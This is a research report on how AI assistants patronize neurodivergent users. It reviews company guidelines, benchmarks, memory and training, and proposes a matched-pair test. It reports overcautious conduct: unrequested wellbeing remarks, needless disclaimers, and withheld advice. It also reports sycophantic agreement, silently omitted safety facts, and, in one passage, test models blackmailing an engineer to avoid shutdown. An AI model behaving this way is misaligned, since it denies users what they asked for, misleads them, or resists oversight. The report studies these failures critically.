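A system prompt gives instructions for one product, while OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution describe how the companies want their models to behave in general. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) ranks rules by who can change them, distinguishing hard rules, which nobody outside the company can override, from defaults, which users or developers can. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec ranks the rules most relevant here as follows.

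| Rule | Can a user turn it off? |
|---|---|
| Don't encourage self-harm, delusions or mania, and try to recognise possible signs of the last two | No |
| Add a brief disclaimer to medical, legal or financial advice where appropriate | No, but a developer can |
| Respond supportively in mental health discussions and gently suggest further help when appropriate | Yes, by asking explicitly |
| Point out when a request may conflict with the user's long-term goals | Yes, and context alone can be enough |

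Under these rules, the organ enthusiast could tell ChatGPT not to bring up her wellbeing, and it should generally comply. But if it mistook her enthusiasm for mania, the hard rule would override her request. That false alarm would be more serious than ordinary overcaution because she couldn't opt out of it.

The Model Spec objects to paternalism in several places, and OpenAI says this is why it makes as many rules as possible easy to override. An assistant with a concern should mention it briefly and then respect the user's decision. In one example, a live video shows someone walking away from a lit stove. The assistant should say nothing until black smoke rises from the pan, and warning the user earlier counts as a mistake.

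The section on delusions and mania gives one example of mania, a user who hasn't slept for two nights, feels close to universal truths and wants to fly to Iceland tomorrow. It has no example of a user who writes with the same energy but is perfectly well. Models learn from contrasts, so adding one might help neurodivergent users more than another general warning against paternalism.

Other parts of the document are less consistent about caution. In one example, a user asks for a resignation letter, and the approved reply holds off on writing it because the user once mentioned saving for a house. Some people would be grateful, but an adult with ADHD who had been thinking about the decision for months might feel that the assistant had assumed he was impulsive.

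Two other rules in the Model Spec apply more directly to style. The facts in an answer to an objective question shouldn't depend on how the user phrased it, which would rule out omitting the mathematics because a message looked odd. The assistant should also ignore irrelevant details and not discriminate based on protected traits. The fairness rule doesn't list disability among its examples, and the mental health sections don't mention neurodivergence. OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, most recently in August 2026, but its release notes list no change to the mania guidance for adults.

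Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, relies less on ranked rules and more on explaining the reasons for them. Claude is meant to care about people's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. The constitution also describes needless caveats, unprompted moralizing, unfounded assumptions of bad intent and condescension about what people can handle as failures rather than safe defaults. That description fits the patronizing reply to the organ enthusiast more closely than anything in the Model Spec's mental health sections.

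The practical difference may be small, because both companies leave the hardest judgement to the model. The model has plenty of instructions to treat an enthusiastic adult as one, but if it mistakes her for someone in a manic episode, its response isn't condescending by its own assessment.

### Disclaimers over time

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested successive generations of models on medical questions. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3 percent in 2022 to 0.97 percent in 2025.

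This is weaker evidence about unrequested disclaimers than it seems. The researchers counted statements that the AI was not qualified to give medical advice, but not suggestions to see a doctor, so a model could drop those statements and still suggest seeing a doctor. Caveats were also often appropriate because the questions were medical, but they almost never are in an answer about gear ratios.

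Companies have also said they are cutting back on caveats and disclaimers. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that GPT-5.3 Instant had fewer unnecessary caveats. It attributed the change to user feedback but gave no figures. In its prompts for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic tells Claude to keep disclaimers brief and devote most of a reply to the answer.

Mental health is an exception. Both of those prompts require Claude to end a purely factual answer about suicide with a note that the topic is sensitive and an offer to help find support. A historian of suicide law would get that note whatever her neurotype or writing style. In an October 2025 update, OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to guide more people towards professional care. Remarks about wellbeing may therefore have become more common while medical disclaimers were disappearing, but the medical study didn't count such remarks.

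## Effects of stated preferences, memory and training

A company's rules apply to every user, but individual users can add their own instructions, as can developers who build products for neurodivergent people. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* uses a benchmark called NDBench to examine the effects of such instructions. Its results are direct evidence of how assistants respond to users who state a diagnosis, but not of how they respond to writing style.

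### Profiles with and without instructions

The researchers gave 24 queries to the chat version of GPT-5 and to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each query asked for help with planning, a technical explanation, support with a distressing experience, or advice on how to seem more normal ("masking bait"). Each model answered every query with no system prompt, with a system prompt describing the user, and with the same description plus four instructions. The four descriptions covered ADHD, autism, dyslexia, and autism with ADHD, for a total of 576 replies.

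The instructions told the model to organize its answer with headings or lists, break tasks into steps beginning with the easiest, avoid advising the user to mask, and acknowledge the user's experience briefly before giving practical advice. Two LLM judges scored the replies for harms, including encouraging the user to mask, and simple programs counted the other features.

| Measure | No system prompt | Profile only | Profile and instructions |
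|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Baseline | 39 tokens longer | 84 tokens longer (22%) |
| Headings per reply | Baseline | 1.6 more | 2.2 more |
| Words per numbered step | Baseline | 6 more | 12.6 more |
| Hedges such as "maybe" or "could" | About 2 per reply | Under 0.5 | Under 0.5 |
| Encouragement to mask, Claude (0 to 4) | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Encouragement to mask, GPT-5 (0 to 4) | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

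The profile alone changed the layout and removed most of the hedging, but it left encouragement to mask almost unchanged. Adding the instructions cut that encouragement by 44 percent in Claude and 36 percent in GPT-5. A developer who wants either model to stop recommending masking therefore has to include an explicit instruction rather than rely on the diagnosis.

The layout may have changed mainly because of the users' stated preferences rather than their neurodivergence, since each profile listed a preferred format, level of detail and tone as well as a diagnosis. Whether the new layout helps is also unclear. Someone with ADHD who uses ChatGPT to shorten documents may not want replies that are 22 percent longer. Less hedging suits people who like directness, but "could" sometimes marks real uncertainty, and nobody checked whether the replies had become overconfident. The models also began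 adding about one emoji per reply, which some users would find helpful for reading tone and others would find childish.

The analysis makes the results look more certain than they should because it treats the 192 baseline replies as separate observations. Without a system prompt, the four profiles are indistinguishable, so those replies came from only 48 different requests, at a setting that makes a model's answers nearly repeatable. The largest effects, such as the extra headings, would probably remain after correcting for this.

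The paper also gives two versions of some results. The masking scores with instructions are 0.50 for GPT-5 and 0.31 for Claude in one passage, as in the table above, but 0.40 and 0.29 in a later one. The later scores would mean cuts of nearly half in both models. Agreement between the judges is 0.835 for masking and 0.735 for the quality of emotional validation in the text, but 0.808 and 0.700 in a table. All four agreement figures exceed the researchers' threshold of 0.67, so the direction of the result is reliable, though its exact size is uncertain.

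### Whether patronizing replies were rare

The judges also gave scores at or near zero for infantilizing, stereotyping, pathologizing and refusals under every condition. The researchers present this as a finding that counts against accounts of language models as broadly patronizing towards neurodivergent users. But in their list of limitations, they say they draw no inferences about whether these harms were present, because the two judges did not agree on them.

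Poor agreement is less damaging than it sounds when the thing being judged is rare. The researchers measured it with Krippendorff's alpha:

Alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If each judge flagged 6 of the 576 replies as pathologizing, with no overlap, the judges would agree on 98 percent of replies, but alpha would be about −0.01, slightly worse than chance. If three of the flagged replies were the same, they would agree on 99 percent, and alpha would still be only about 0.5. A low alpha is therefore to be expected if pathologizing was rare and slightly ambiguous.

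The low scores could also mean that the judges were bad at spotting the problem. Both judges came from the same class of models as the ones they were judging, and a model that offers unrequested concern as kindness may also score it as kindness. On DisaBench, automated classifiers missed nearly all the answers that people had judged harmful. No neurodivergent person rated any of the NDBench replies, and NDBench did not vary how the queries were written. The low scores are reasonable evidence that crude insults and labels were uncommon in these two models, but poor evidence about subtler responses, such as a polite remark on taking breaks. They provide no evidence about how the models respond to users who don't disclose that they are neurodivergent.

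### When a user asks how to seem normal

In one of the masking-bait queries, a user's boss keeps telling them to "read the room" in meetings, and the user asks how to force themselves to act more normal. Without a system prompt, both models gave practical advice on behaving like a neurotypical person in a meeting, but with the profile and instructions, both challenged the question. The line "That's a them problem, not a you problem" appeared in one of those replies.

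There is a good case that this respects the user. They don't know what the boss means, and acting normal won't help them find out. The other reply proposed a system for turning the boss's vague cue into something "concrete and observable", which is more useful than advice to smile. Masking is also associated with depression and anxiety, and someone may ask how to conform only because nobody has suggested an alternative.

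But the user asked a question and has a job to keep. One sentence about the workplace doesn't give a model enough information to judge whether the problem lies with the user or the workplace, and the user will face the consequences if the model is wrong and the boss disagrees. Many neurodivergent adults mask deliberately, and about half of those Giri and colleagues interviewed used AI to do it. A neurotypical person who asked how to seem more confident in meetings would probably get tips, without being asked to consider whether that was a reasonable goal. Withholding those tips from an autistic person is therefore patronizing, even if the wording is supportive.

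The objection seems right about replies that leave out what the user asked for. A reply can challenge the word "normal" and still answer. It could explain that "read the room" often means noticing when people want to move on, list what colleagues are likely to expect, mention that some of this is tiring to keep up, and suggest asking the boss for a plainer signal. The user can then decide how much of it to do. NDBench's instruction that the model offer "adaptive strategies rather than conformity advice" rules out part of that answer. A lower masking score could therefore mean that a model puts less pressure on users to mask, or gives less help to those who have chosen to.

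It also matters who writes the instruction. If an autistic user puts "never advise me to mask" in their own settings, an assistant that follows it is doing what they asked, but a company that adds the same line for everyone who mentions autism has made the choice for them. The NDBench researchers acknowledge that they wrote their instructions without involving neurodivergent communities. A narrower default would be easier to defend, in which the assistant doesn't suggest masking to users who haven't asked about it but answers those who have.

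### Memory and custom instructions as control

Users can make such choices in advance. Many assistants let people write custom instructions that apply to every conversation. Many also keep a memory, a list of notes about the user drawn from earlier chats. The software usually adds these notes as plain text to the system prompt of each new conversation (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *PersistBench*).

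This lets neurodivergent users state a need once instead of at the start of every chat, which matters to someone who finds prompting hard. It also lets them state the need without mentioning a diagnosis. The organ enthusiast could write "take my questions literally, give me the mathematics, and don't comment on my wellbeing unless I bring it up" without revealing whether she is autistic.

Users can control an assistant's memory only to the extent that they know what it has stored. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) includes a survey with instructions for finding and copying ChatGPT memories, and a question about whether participants had known the feature existed. Some stored notes may also describe things the user never meant as lasting facts.

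Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, gave five models ordinary conversations, such as one about organizing a garage, in which the user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. The models then wrote their own memory notes. Four of them recorded the remark in at least 99 percent of cases, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 78 percent. In one note, GPT-6 Luna turned the remark into a general instruction to "use gentle, reassuring language and avoid making tasks feel overwhelming". A user who made such a remark once could get gentle language for months, even on unrelated topics.

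### How one disclosure affects unrelated answers

Researchers call it over-personalization when an assistant uses what it knows about someone where that information doesn't belong. For example, a user might mention her autism in one conversation and ask about gears in another. If the assistant begins its answer with "Since you're autistic, I'll keep this simple", it brings information from one part of her life into another and patronizes her.

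PersistBench tests for such leaks with 200 sets of stored notes, each paired with a question to which some of the notes are irrelevant. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53 percent. Pulipaka and colleagues used a search program to find combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, then kept the most effective ones, so the rate doesn't measure how often users encounter the problem. The result does show that the weakness is widespread and was still present in models as recent as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

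Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, report that adding memory lowered models' scores by 26 to 61 percent on a test of over-personalization. Part of this drop was inevitable, because a model without memory has no information about the user to bring up. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory and 38 with one of the memory systems. A more informative result is that memory made GPT-4o-mini worse at resisting false statements about subjects connected with the user's profile. Its score fell from 81 to between 38 and 44, depending on the memory system, although the false statements were the same.

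Hu and colleagues also found that the memory software fetched notes even when none were relevant, and that the models gave more than twice as much attention to the notes as to the question, after adjusting for length. This suggests that a model may use a note just because it is there. A note saying "autistic" could then affect an answer even if the model has no particular prejudice about autism.

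Neither benchmark tests neurodivergence separately, so their results apply to autism disclosures only by analogy. Wohn and colleagues show directly that advice changes when the user has just typed the word "autistic", but apparently nobody has measured how much a disclosure made months earlier changes it.

People don't seem to want much of this personalization. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compared answers written with and without access to memories. When models were instructed to use memories conservatively, users preferred the personalized answer in 43.3 percent of comparisons, only slightly more often than they preferred the other one. The figure fell to 38.7 percent with an ordinary prompt and 34.6 percent with one that encouraged personalization.

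*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) classifies remembered facts about a user by how much they should influence a given answer. Some should have no influence, such as a taste for Sichuan food when the user asks about the weather. Others may inform the answer, as the same taste might when the user orders dinner. A few should always govern it, such as being vegetarian when the user orders food. By this standard, a request to avoid idioms should govern nearly every answer, while an autism diagnosis should have no influence on most. Products that store both in the same list give the model little help in telling them apart.

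Grouping the notes by area of life, instead of presenting them as one long list, reduced leaks on PersistBench by an average of 8.8 percent across seven models (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*). The change is easy to make, but it would leave most of the leaks in place.

### When a request for short answers removes a warning

Following a user's sincere style preferences can also do harm. Some people with ADHD or dyslexia ask for short answers because long ones are hard to read. Cahyono studied what short answers leave out, using 100 everyday questions for which the user needed two or three facts to decide safely. In one, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain, and needs to know about carbon monoxide.

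The table shows how often answers left out at least one of these facts, with and without the stored line "Prefers short, simple answers". The last column shows the share of answers that chose for the user without explaining the trade-off, across 20 questions that depend on the user's priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy. Without the stored line, at most 3 percent did this.

| Model | Missing a critical fact, no preference | Missing a critical fact, short answers preferred | Chose for the user, short answers preferred |
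|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 33% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 3% |

Between 78 and 96 percent of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Even a short answer could include the omitted fact, as one 23-word answer from Gemini did when it warned the user to keep the generator at a distance. Language models wrote the questions and scored the answers. An omission counted only if both judges found the fact entirely absent, so the figures may be slightly low.

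A description of the user can have a similar effect even without a request. Three of the five models omitted critical facts 7 to 12 percentage points more often when notes said the user was anxious about detailed health or money information and "not good with numbers" than when the notes were irrelevant. The notes mentioned no diagnosis, so the result is only indirect evidence about the effect of a stored note about autism, ADHD or dyslexia.

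When a question about a generator calls for a carbon monoxide warning, this report doesn't count the warning as an unrequested disclaimer, even though the user didn't ask for it. A user tired of being told to see a therapist might reasonably tell an assistant to stop adding warnings, and a model that takes this literally could leave out the carbon monoxide warning too. A more precise instruction, such as "use short sentences and don't comment on my mental health", might avoid the problem, though nobody seems to have compared the two wordings.

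Cahyono tested two remedies for users whose notes described them as anxious and keen on brevity, and who also asked the model to keep it simple. The first was an instruction never to omit decisive information and to admit when details had been left out. This mostly led the model to admit omissions rather than avoid them. Gemini's silent omissions fell from 54 to 5 percent of answers, but the share of answers lacking a critical fact fell only from 68 to 58 percent. In the second, the model listed the essential points using the question and the relevant facts, without seeing the user's profile, and then wrote a reply that suited the user. This restored more of the missing content than the first remedy in four of the five models.

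### Deferring on manner without deferring on facts

The two-step method works because it separates deference on manner from deference on facts. The user should decide the manner of a response, including its length, order, tone, literalness, and whether the assistant says "autistic person" or "person with autism". But the assistant shouldn't change its factual claims to suit the user, because that is sycophantic and respecting the user doesn't require it.

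If the organ enthusiast asks for blunt answers without praise, the assistant should give them. If she then insists that every gear ratio matches standard tuning exactly, it should tell her bluntly that none of them can equal the twelfth root of two. Agreeing with her because her profile describes her as sensitive to criticism would also be condescending, since it assumes that she can't cope with being wrong.

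Memory seems to make this distinction harder for models. PersistBench includes 200 cases in which a user's stored beliefs or traits should not influence a factual answer, and the median model failed 97 percent of them. The same search for difficult cases inflates this figure, but most models failed over 90 percent. Replies were most sycophantic when the stored notes invited the model to validate the user's identity. This is a particular risk with instructions to provide validation, like those in NDBench. With them, GPT-5's validation quality score rose from 1.70 to 3.31 out of 4, but the benchmark did not measure whether the model also became more willing to agree with false claims.

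A request such as "Don't tell me I'm wrong" sounds like a matter of tone, but following it literally would leave errors uncorrected. The assistant can soften the correction but should not omit it. For a decision such as whether to go to a party, the user is the authority on how tired they are and how much they want to go, so the assistant should set out what follows from each choice rather than correct the user. If a user asks the assistant to stop remarking on her enthusiasm, it should stop, but her request gives it no reason to stay silent if she later writes that she has been awake for three days.

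### Who decides what a good reply is

Instructions have to counteract what the model learned in training, so changing the training might help people who never write instructions. Researchers have tried profiles and instructions designed with neurodivergence in mind, but none of the training methods described below appears to have a published trial on how models treat neurodivergent users.

In preference training, raters compare pairs of replies, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model gives each reply a score, and the assistant learns to write replies that score well. In the standard version, the scores fit the raters' choices like this:

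Share of raters who prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Training on pooled ratings can override a minority's preferences. Suppose that 20 percent of raters are neurodivergent and 70 percent of them prefer a plain answer, while 65 percent of the other raters prefer the same answer with some reassurance added. Overall, 58 percent of choices favour reassurance, so the reassuring reply scores about 0.32 higher. An assistant trained only to maximize the score would then add reassurance every time, even for the 42 percent who preferred the plain answer. In practice, developers limit how much training can change the model, which reduces this effect.

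In this example, the proportion of raters who are neurodivergent already matches the high end of estimates for the general population. Recruiting more of them would therefore help only if developers also recorded which raters preferred which replies, or trained the reward model to account for how the best reply depends on what the user has asked for. Companies publish little about their raters, so it is hard to say how far current practice falls short.

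Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested whether reward models handle some styles less well than others. They used a set of rules to translate 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, from standard American English into African American English. After the prompts and replies were translated, all 17 reward models became less accurate at picking the better reply, by an average of 4 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant in 12 of the models. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, one model correctly scored a refusal above a reply that revealed the PIN, but it reversed that ranking when the prompt was in African American English.

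The reward models also gave lower scores to the translated replies than to the originals, and for most models the gap was large. Awkward wording may partly explain this, since earlier raters had found such translations only moderately natural. When Mire and colleagues used pairs of texts written by people, nine of the 17 models scored the dialect higher, six scored it lower and two showed no reliable difference. This second test is weaker in another way, because the texts were not replies to anything and the researchers had to leave the prompt empty.

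The loss of accuracy is the result most likely to apply to neurodivergent users. If a reward model is worse at recognizing good answers to messages full of dyslexic misspellings, the assistant will learn less from training about how to answer such messages well. There is less reason to expect this for autistic writing that is spelled correctly. If the reward model penalized the style itself, that would affect how the assistant writes, and might discourage the directness that many autistic users ask for. Both possibilities would be easy to check by running an open reward model on restyled prompts.

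### Teaching reasons as well as examples

Developers can also train a model on a written description of how they want it to behave. According to *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document plays a crucial role in Claude's training. A principle on neurodivergence might state that an intense interest is not evidence of distress, and that any comment on a user's state of mind needs a basis in what the user has said. Developers could add contrasting examples, such as the organ enthusiast and a user who hasn't slept for three nights.

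The best evidence on how to teach such a principle comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study of a very different problem. The researchers tried to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training it on about 10,000 examples of a model declining to misbehave in similar situations only cut the rate of misbehaviour from 22 to 15 percent. When the model in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

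Training a model on conversations in which Claude advised a user facing a dilemma worked as well as training on close copies of the test, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on the advice conversations also did better in a separate, broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can be more effective than demonstrating the behaviour, and that doing both seems to work best.

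Training a model on thousands of plain answers to long messages about organs might only teach it to stop fussing over those messages. A dyslexic user with a badly spelled question about tax might see no change. Explaining to the model why the fussing is wrong is more likely to help that user too. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this idea. It found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values if they had first been trained on documents about different sets of principles.

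The analogy is limited because blackmail is easy to recognize and nearly always wrong, whereas a remark about sleep is right in one conversation and insulting in another. A model could learn the principle too broadly and ignore real signs of a crisis. The experiments also used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are several generations old. More recent experience at Anthropic is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

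These findings are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious kind of training produced a narrow fix. Together they suggest that a company should check directly whether a general commitment to avoid paternalism, even one trained into the model, covers autistic or dyslexic users, rather than assume it does.

A reliable measure would also make training easier. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods that reduced ten known failures, including sycophancy, and outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers. This was possible because public benchmarks existed for those failures. The closest equivalent for pathologizing is the NDBench score on which two judges disagreed, and an agent that optimized a score like that might learn only to get high marks from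 the judges.

### Training on matched pairs

Another proposal is to train a model directly to treat matched pairs alike. Developers would take a request, produce a second version with the same content in a different style, and have the model answer both. The reward could take this form:

Reward = quality of reply A + quality of reply B − λ × difference in substance between A and B

Here λ sets how heavily to penalize unequal treatment. "Substance" would cover facts, recommendations, level of difficulty and unrequested remarks about the user, but not layout or tone. Without the quality terms, a model could make its answers equal by giving both users the worse one. Developers would also have to leave out pairs that differ in what the user requests, such as when one message asks for no idioms, because training on them would teach the model to ignore stated needs.

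The hardest part is producing the pairs of messages. Rizvi and colleagues found that a model rewriting messages in an "autistic" style tends to either change nothing or produce a caricature, so the training might only make assistants fairer to people who write like the caricature. Developers could pay consenting neurodivergent people to write or restyle the messages, though this would be slow. Dyslexia is probably the easiest place to start, because developers could insert misspellings from real writing without changing anything else.

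Such training could also hide the problem. A reward that penalizes remarks about wellbeing would remove the remarks, which are easy to detect, but the model might still give some users simpler answers. Its written reasoning may not reveal this. Lindsey reports growing concern that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and therefore favours inspecting their internal activations. For the organ enthusiast, a simpler check would be whether the answer still includes the twelfth root of two.

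## How to test an assistant for unequal treatment

A company that changes its training or instructions to help neurodivergent users needs a way to check whether the change worked. Researchers can already do this for users who disclose a diagnosis. For users who don't, the direct test would be to give an assistant the same request many times, sometimes written in a neurodivergent person's style and sometimes in a neurotypical person's. The design below borrows most of its parts from studies of dialect, disclosure and eating disorders. Those studies are only analogous, but the results of this test would be direct evidence about style.

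### Collecting the messages

Using a model to write autistic-sounding messages would probably ruin the test, because most of the models that Rizvi and colleagues tried barely distinguished an autistic voice from a neurotypical one. Models can also exaggerate. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, found that GPT-4 was especially prone to caricature when it simulated marginalized groups and when the topic was general and uncontroversial, as most topics people bring to an assistant are. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) reports that models' answers in the voice of a group were less varied than real people's for every group tested. If an assistant responded badly to many model-written messages, it might be reacting to the same stereotype each time.

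Forum posts are real, but it is often unclear who wrote them. Chambers and Kelley noticed that several older posts in autism forums came from relatives of autistic people. They filtered out posts with phrases such as "my daughter", which also removed posts by some autistic parents. The posters also hadn't agreed to take part, and their posts weren't requests to an assistant.

Ideally, researchers would pay autistic people, people with ADHD, dyslexic people and neurotypical people for their writing. Participants could contribute messages they have already sent to an assistant, which they wrote without a researcher in mind, and write new ones for set tasks. The researchers should record whether each participant has a formal diagnosis, has more than one condition, or used a spellchecker. Messages that mention a diagnosis belong in a separate test of how the assistant responds to disclosure.

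Paying people per message would give slow writers a lower hourly wage, which especially matters for dyslexic people. Smith and colleagues paid $4.50 for a survey they expected to take 15 minutes, and paid up to $4 more to people who needed longer.

Contributors should know that companies' models will process their text, and should decide whether it can be published. Chambers and Kelley kept their collection private because of the risk of misuse. A set of messages labelled by diagnosis could be used to train the kind of classifier that Jaiswal and Washington deleted. Keeping the messages private would also stop developers from training their models on them.

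### Making matched pairs

The test needs pairs of messages with the same content in different styles. One way to make a pair is for someone to list everything a neurodivergent person's message contains and for a neurotypical person to write a new message from the list. An editor could rewrite the original instead, but editors tend to tidy, and the assistant might then respond to the tidying. In half of the pairs, a neurodivergent person should write from a list of what a neurotypical person's message contains, so that any stiffness from working from a list affects both styles equally.

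Three people who don't know who wrote each version should then compare the facts, the question and any feelings expressed in the two messages. They should also judge whether a complete answer to one would be a complete answer to the other. If any of them says no, the researchers should revise the pair or drop it.

The organ enthusiast's twelve gear ratios are content, so both versions must include them and can differ only in features such as order, formality and literal phrasing. But the habit of including so much detail may be what attracts unrequested concern, and matched pairs wouldn't detect its effect. The researchers could therefore add a looser comparison, in which neurodivergent and neurotypical people hear the same task in a short recording and write whatever they like. This would capture the whole difference in how assistants respond to the two groups, but it wouldn't separate the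 effect of style from that of detail.

The styles may also be almost indistinguishable, since the measured differences between autistic and non-autistic writing are small. If so, similar replies would show very little about how the assistant handles a distinctive style. Researchers could ask readers to guess which message in each pair came from a neurodivergent person, then check whether the assistant's replies differ more for pairs that are easy to tell apart. Dropping the subtle pairs would be a mistake, because the remaining pairs would be the ones closest to the stereotype.

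### Second-language and hurried writing

An assistant that adds a disclaimer when it replies to a dyslexic person may do the same for anyone who misspells words. To help explain any difference in replies, the researchers need more versions of each request, written from the same list of contents. People using a second language would write one, and neurotypical people typing on a phone under a time limit would write another. A second ordinary version, by a different neurotypical writer, would show how much replies vary between two such wordings.

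| Versions that draw more disclaimers than the ordinary ones | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Neurodivergent only | Something particular to neurodivergent style |
| Neurodivergent and hurried | Shared features, such as missing punctuation or sudden changes of subject |
| Neurodivergent, hurried and second-language | Sensitivity to unusual text in general |
| None | No sign that style adds disclaimers, if the test is large enough |

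Sensitivity to unusual text in general would still harm neurodivergent users, but it would be a different problem, and teaching the model about autism probably wouldn't fix it.

### Requests and conversations

The requests should include ordinary questions, such as one about gear ratios; emotional ones, such as how to answer a friend after an argument; and high-stakes ones about medication, debt or housing. An assistant might treat all users alike when they ask about tax forms but become protective when a literal-minded user describes an argument. Some concern is appropriate in emotional conversations, so researchers should compare how much concern the assistant shows in response to each version of a request, rather than count every kind remark as a failure.

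Long conversations are harder to control. Wang and colleagues limited their eating-disorder study to single replies after a pilot in which simulated users steered the conversation away from the original question. A fixed script prevents this if every user message makes sense whatever the assistant has just written. Researchers can also replay a stored conversation, changing only the style of the user's messages, and collect the next reply. Replaying keeps everything else equal but can't show how one patronizing reply leads to another, so a thorough test would use both methods.

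Researchers should run the test in the consumer app as well as through the API, because banners, model switching and reminders about long conversations may exist only in the app. They should use new accounts with memory turned off, so a stored profile can't affect the result. They should run each message perhaps ten times, with the versions in random order over the same few days, in case the company updates the model during the test.

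### What to score

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of factual claims that an expert considers correct |
| Completeness | The share of essential points in the reply, from a list written in advance |
| Refusals | Whether the assistant declined or evaded the request |
| Unrequested disclaimers | Any warning, caveat or referral that the request does not call for |
| Mentions of mental health | Any remark about the user's mood, coping, sleep or possible diagnosis |
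| Simplified language | The reading level, and whether technical terms and equations remain |
| Direction of advice | Where the advice falls on a scale from cautious to bold |

Every score has to be able to go up or down, unlike the notation score Upadhyay and colleagues used. The scores also need to include refusals. Wang and colleagues left them out of their safety scores, which made almost no difference because only 0.04 percent of replies were refusals. But if an assistant refused one group much more often, leaving out refusals would hide its worst behaviour.

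Raters need to know what the user asked so they can tell whether a disclaimer was requested. But if they read the original message, its style may influence them too. They could instead read a neutral summary of the request, followed by the reply.

Running five versions of 200 requests ten times each would produce 10,000 replies, too many for people to rate in full. An LLM judge could score them all if people checked a large sample. When Wang and colleagues compared their judge with a clinician, the two gave the same risk label in 74 percent of cases. The judge gave a lower label in 18 percent and a higher one in 7 percent. Part of the disagreement may have arisen because the judge read the users' posts and the clinician didn't.

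Researchers should compare the judge's ratings with people's ratings separately for each writing style. A judge that is more lenient when the user writes oddly could create a false difference between versions or hide a real one, whereas equal leniency towards every reply has a limited effect on the comparison.

### Existing condescension detectors

Researchers have built tools to detect condescension, though not for testing AI assistants. For *Don't Patronize Me!*, Pérez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert (2020) collected 10,637 paragraphs containing words such as "disabled", "refugee" or "homeless" from news stories in 20 countries. Two annotators looked for patronizing language, and a third settled their sharpest disagreements. This process identified 995 patronizing paragraphs. The researchers' best classifier found 69 percent of these, and 73 percent of the paragraphs it flagged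 were patronizing.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PclGPT*, trained language models to detect condescending language. They used a list of 379 condescending terms to select Reddit text for the English model, then trained it on labelled examples, including the news paragraphs. On those paragraphs, it scored 81 out of 100 on a combined measure of precision and coverage. The best older classifier scored 77, and GPT-4, which had no task-specific training, scored 54.

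These detectors would probably transfer poorly to an assistant's replies. News stories describe a group to other readers, while an assistant addresses the person directly. A reply to someone who has disclosed nothing may not contain a word like "disabled". The dataset's categories for assuming something about people without evidence and for advising them about their own situation are fairly close to what a patronized user experiences, but the best classifier scored only 60 and 51 out of 100 on them, respectively. It scored 89 on language that presents the writer as a benefactor, which often contains giveaway words such as "us", "they" and "help".

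A detector also can't flag omissions, such as the equations missing from the Black–Scholes answer, or measure whether a remark about taking breaks suits the user.

Wang and Potts (2019), in *TalkDown*, come closer, because they studied remarks that one Reddit user made to another. They started from replies that quoted a comment and called it condescending, and found that a classifier did better when its input also included the text before the quotation. But people on Reddit are often arguing, while an assistant's condescension is usually friendly. The sample also started from remarks that somebody had objected to, and a user may not object to a simplified answer if they never learn that there was a fuller one.

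The news classifier would raise too many false alarms even if it worked as well on an assistant's replies as it did on news. Its results imply that it wrongly flagged about 2.6 percent of ordinary paragraphs. If 1 percent of an assistant's replies were patronizing, only about one flag in five would be correct. The datasets are more useful as a source of categories for human raters, who can check replies for unfounded assumptions and unwanted advice.

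### Who should judge the replies

Neurodivergent people should set the standard for what counts as patronizing, because they are the ones the replies affect. Other people may judge differently, so a test should include some of them for comparison, as Phutane and colleagues did with 60 non-disabled people. Where possible, dyslexic people should rate replies to dyslexic writers, since an autistic rater has no special knowledge of what it is like to read with dyslexia. Experts should still judge whether the replies are factually correct.

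Raters of an assistant's replies need training in what each category means, but the training should not teach them which replies the researchers dislike. For AUTALIC, Rizvi and colleagues gave their nine annotators a glossary and an orientation on the history of prejudice against autistic people. Those who finished their labelling sooner after the orientation agreed more with the others. This may be because the orientation clarified the task, or because its opinions were still fresh in their minds. Smith and colleagues recruited only people with a degree and some training in disability or diversity, who were probably well informed but not typical.

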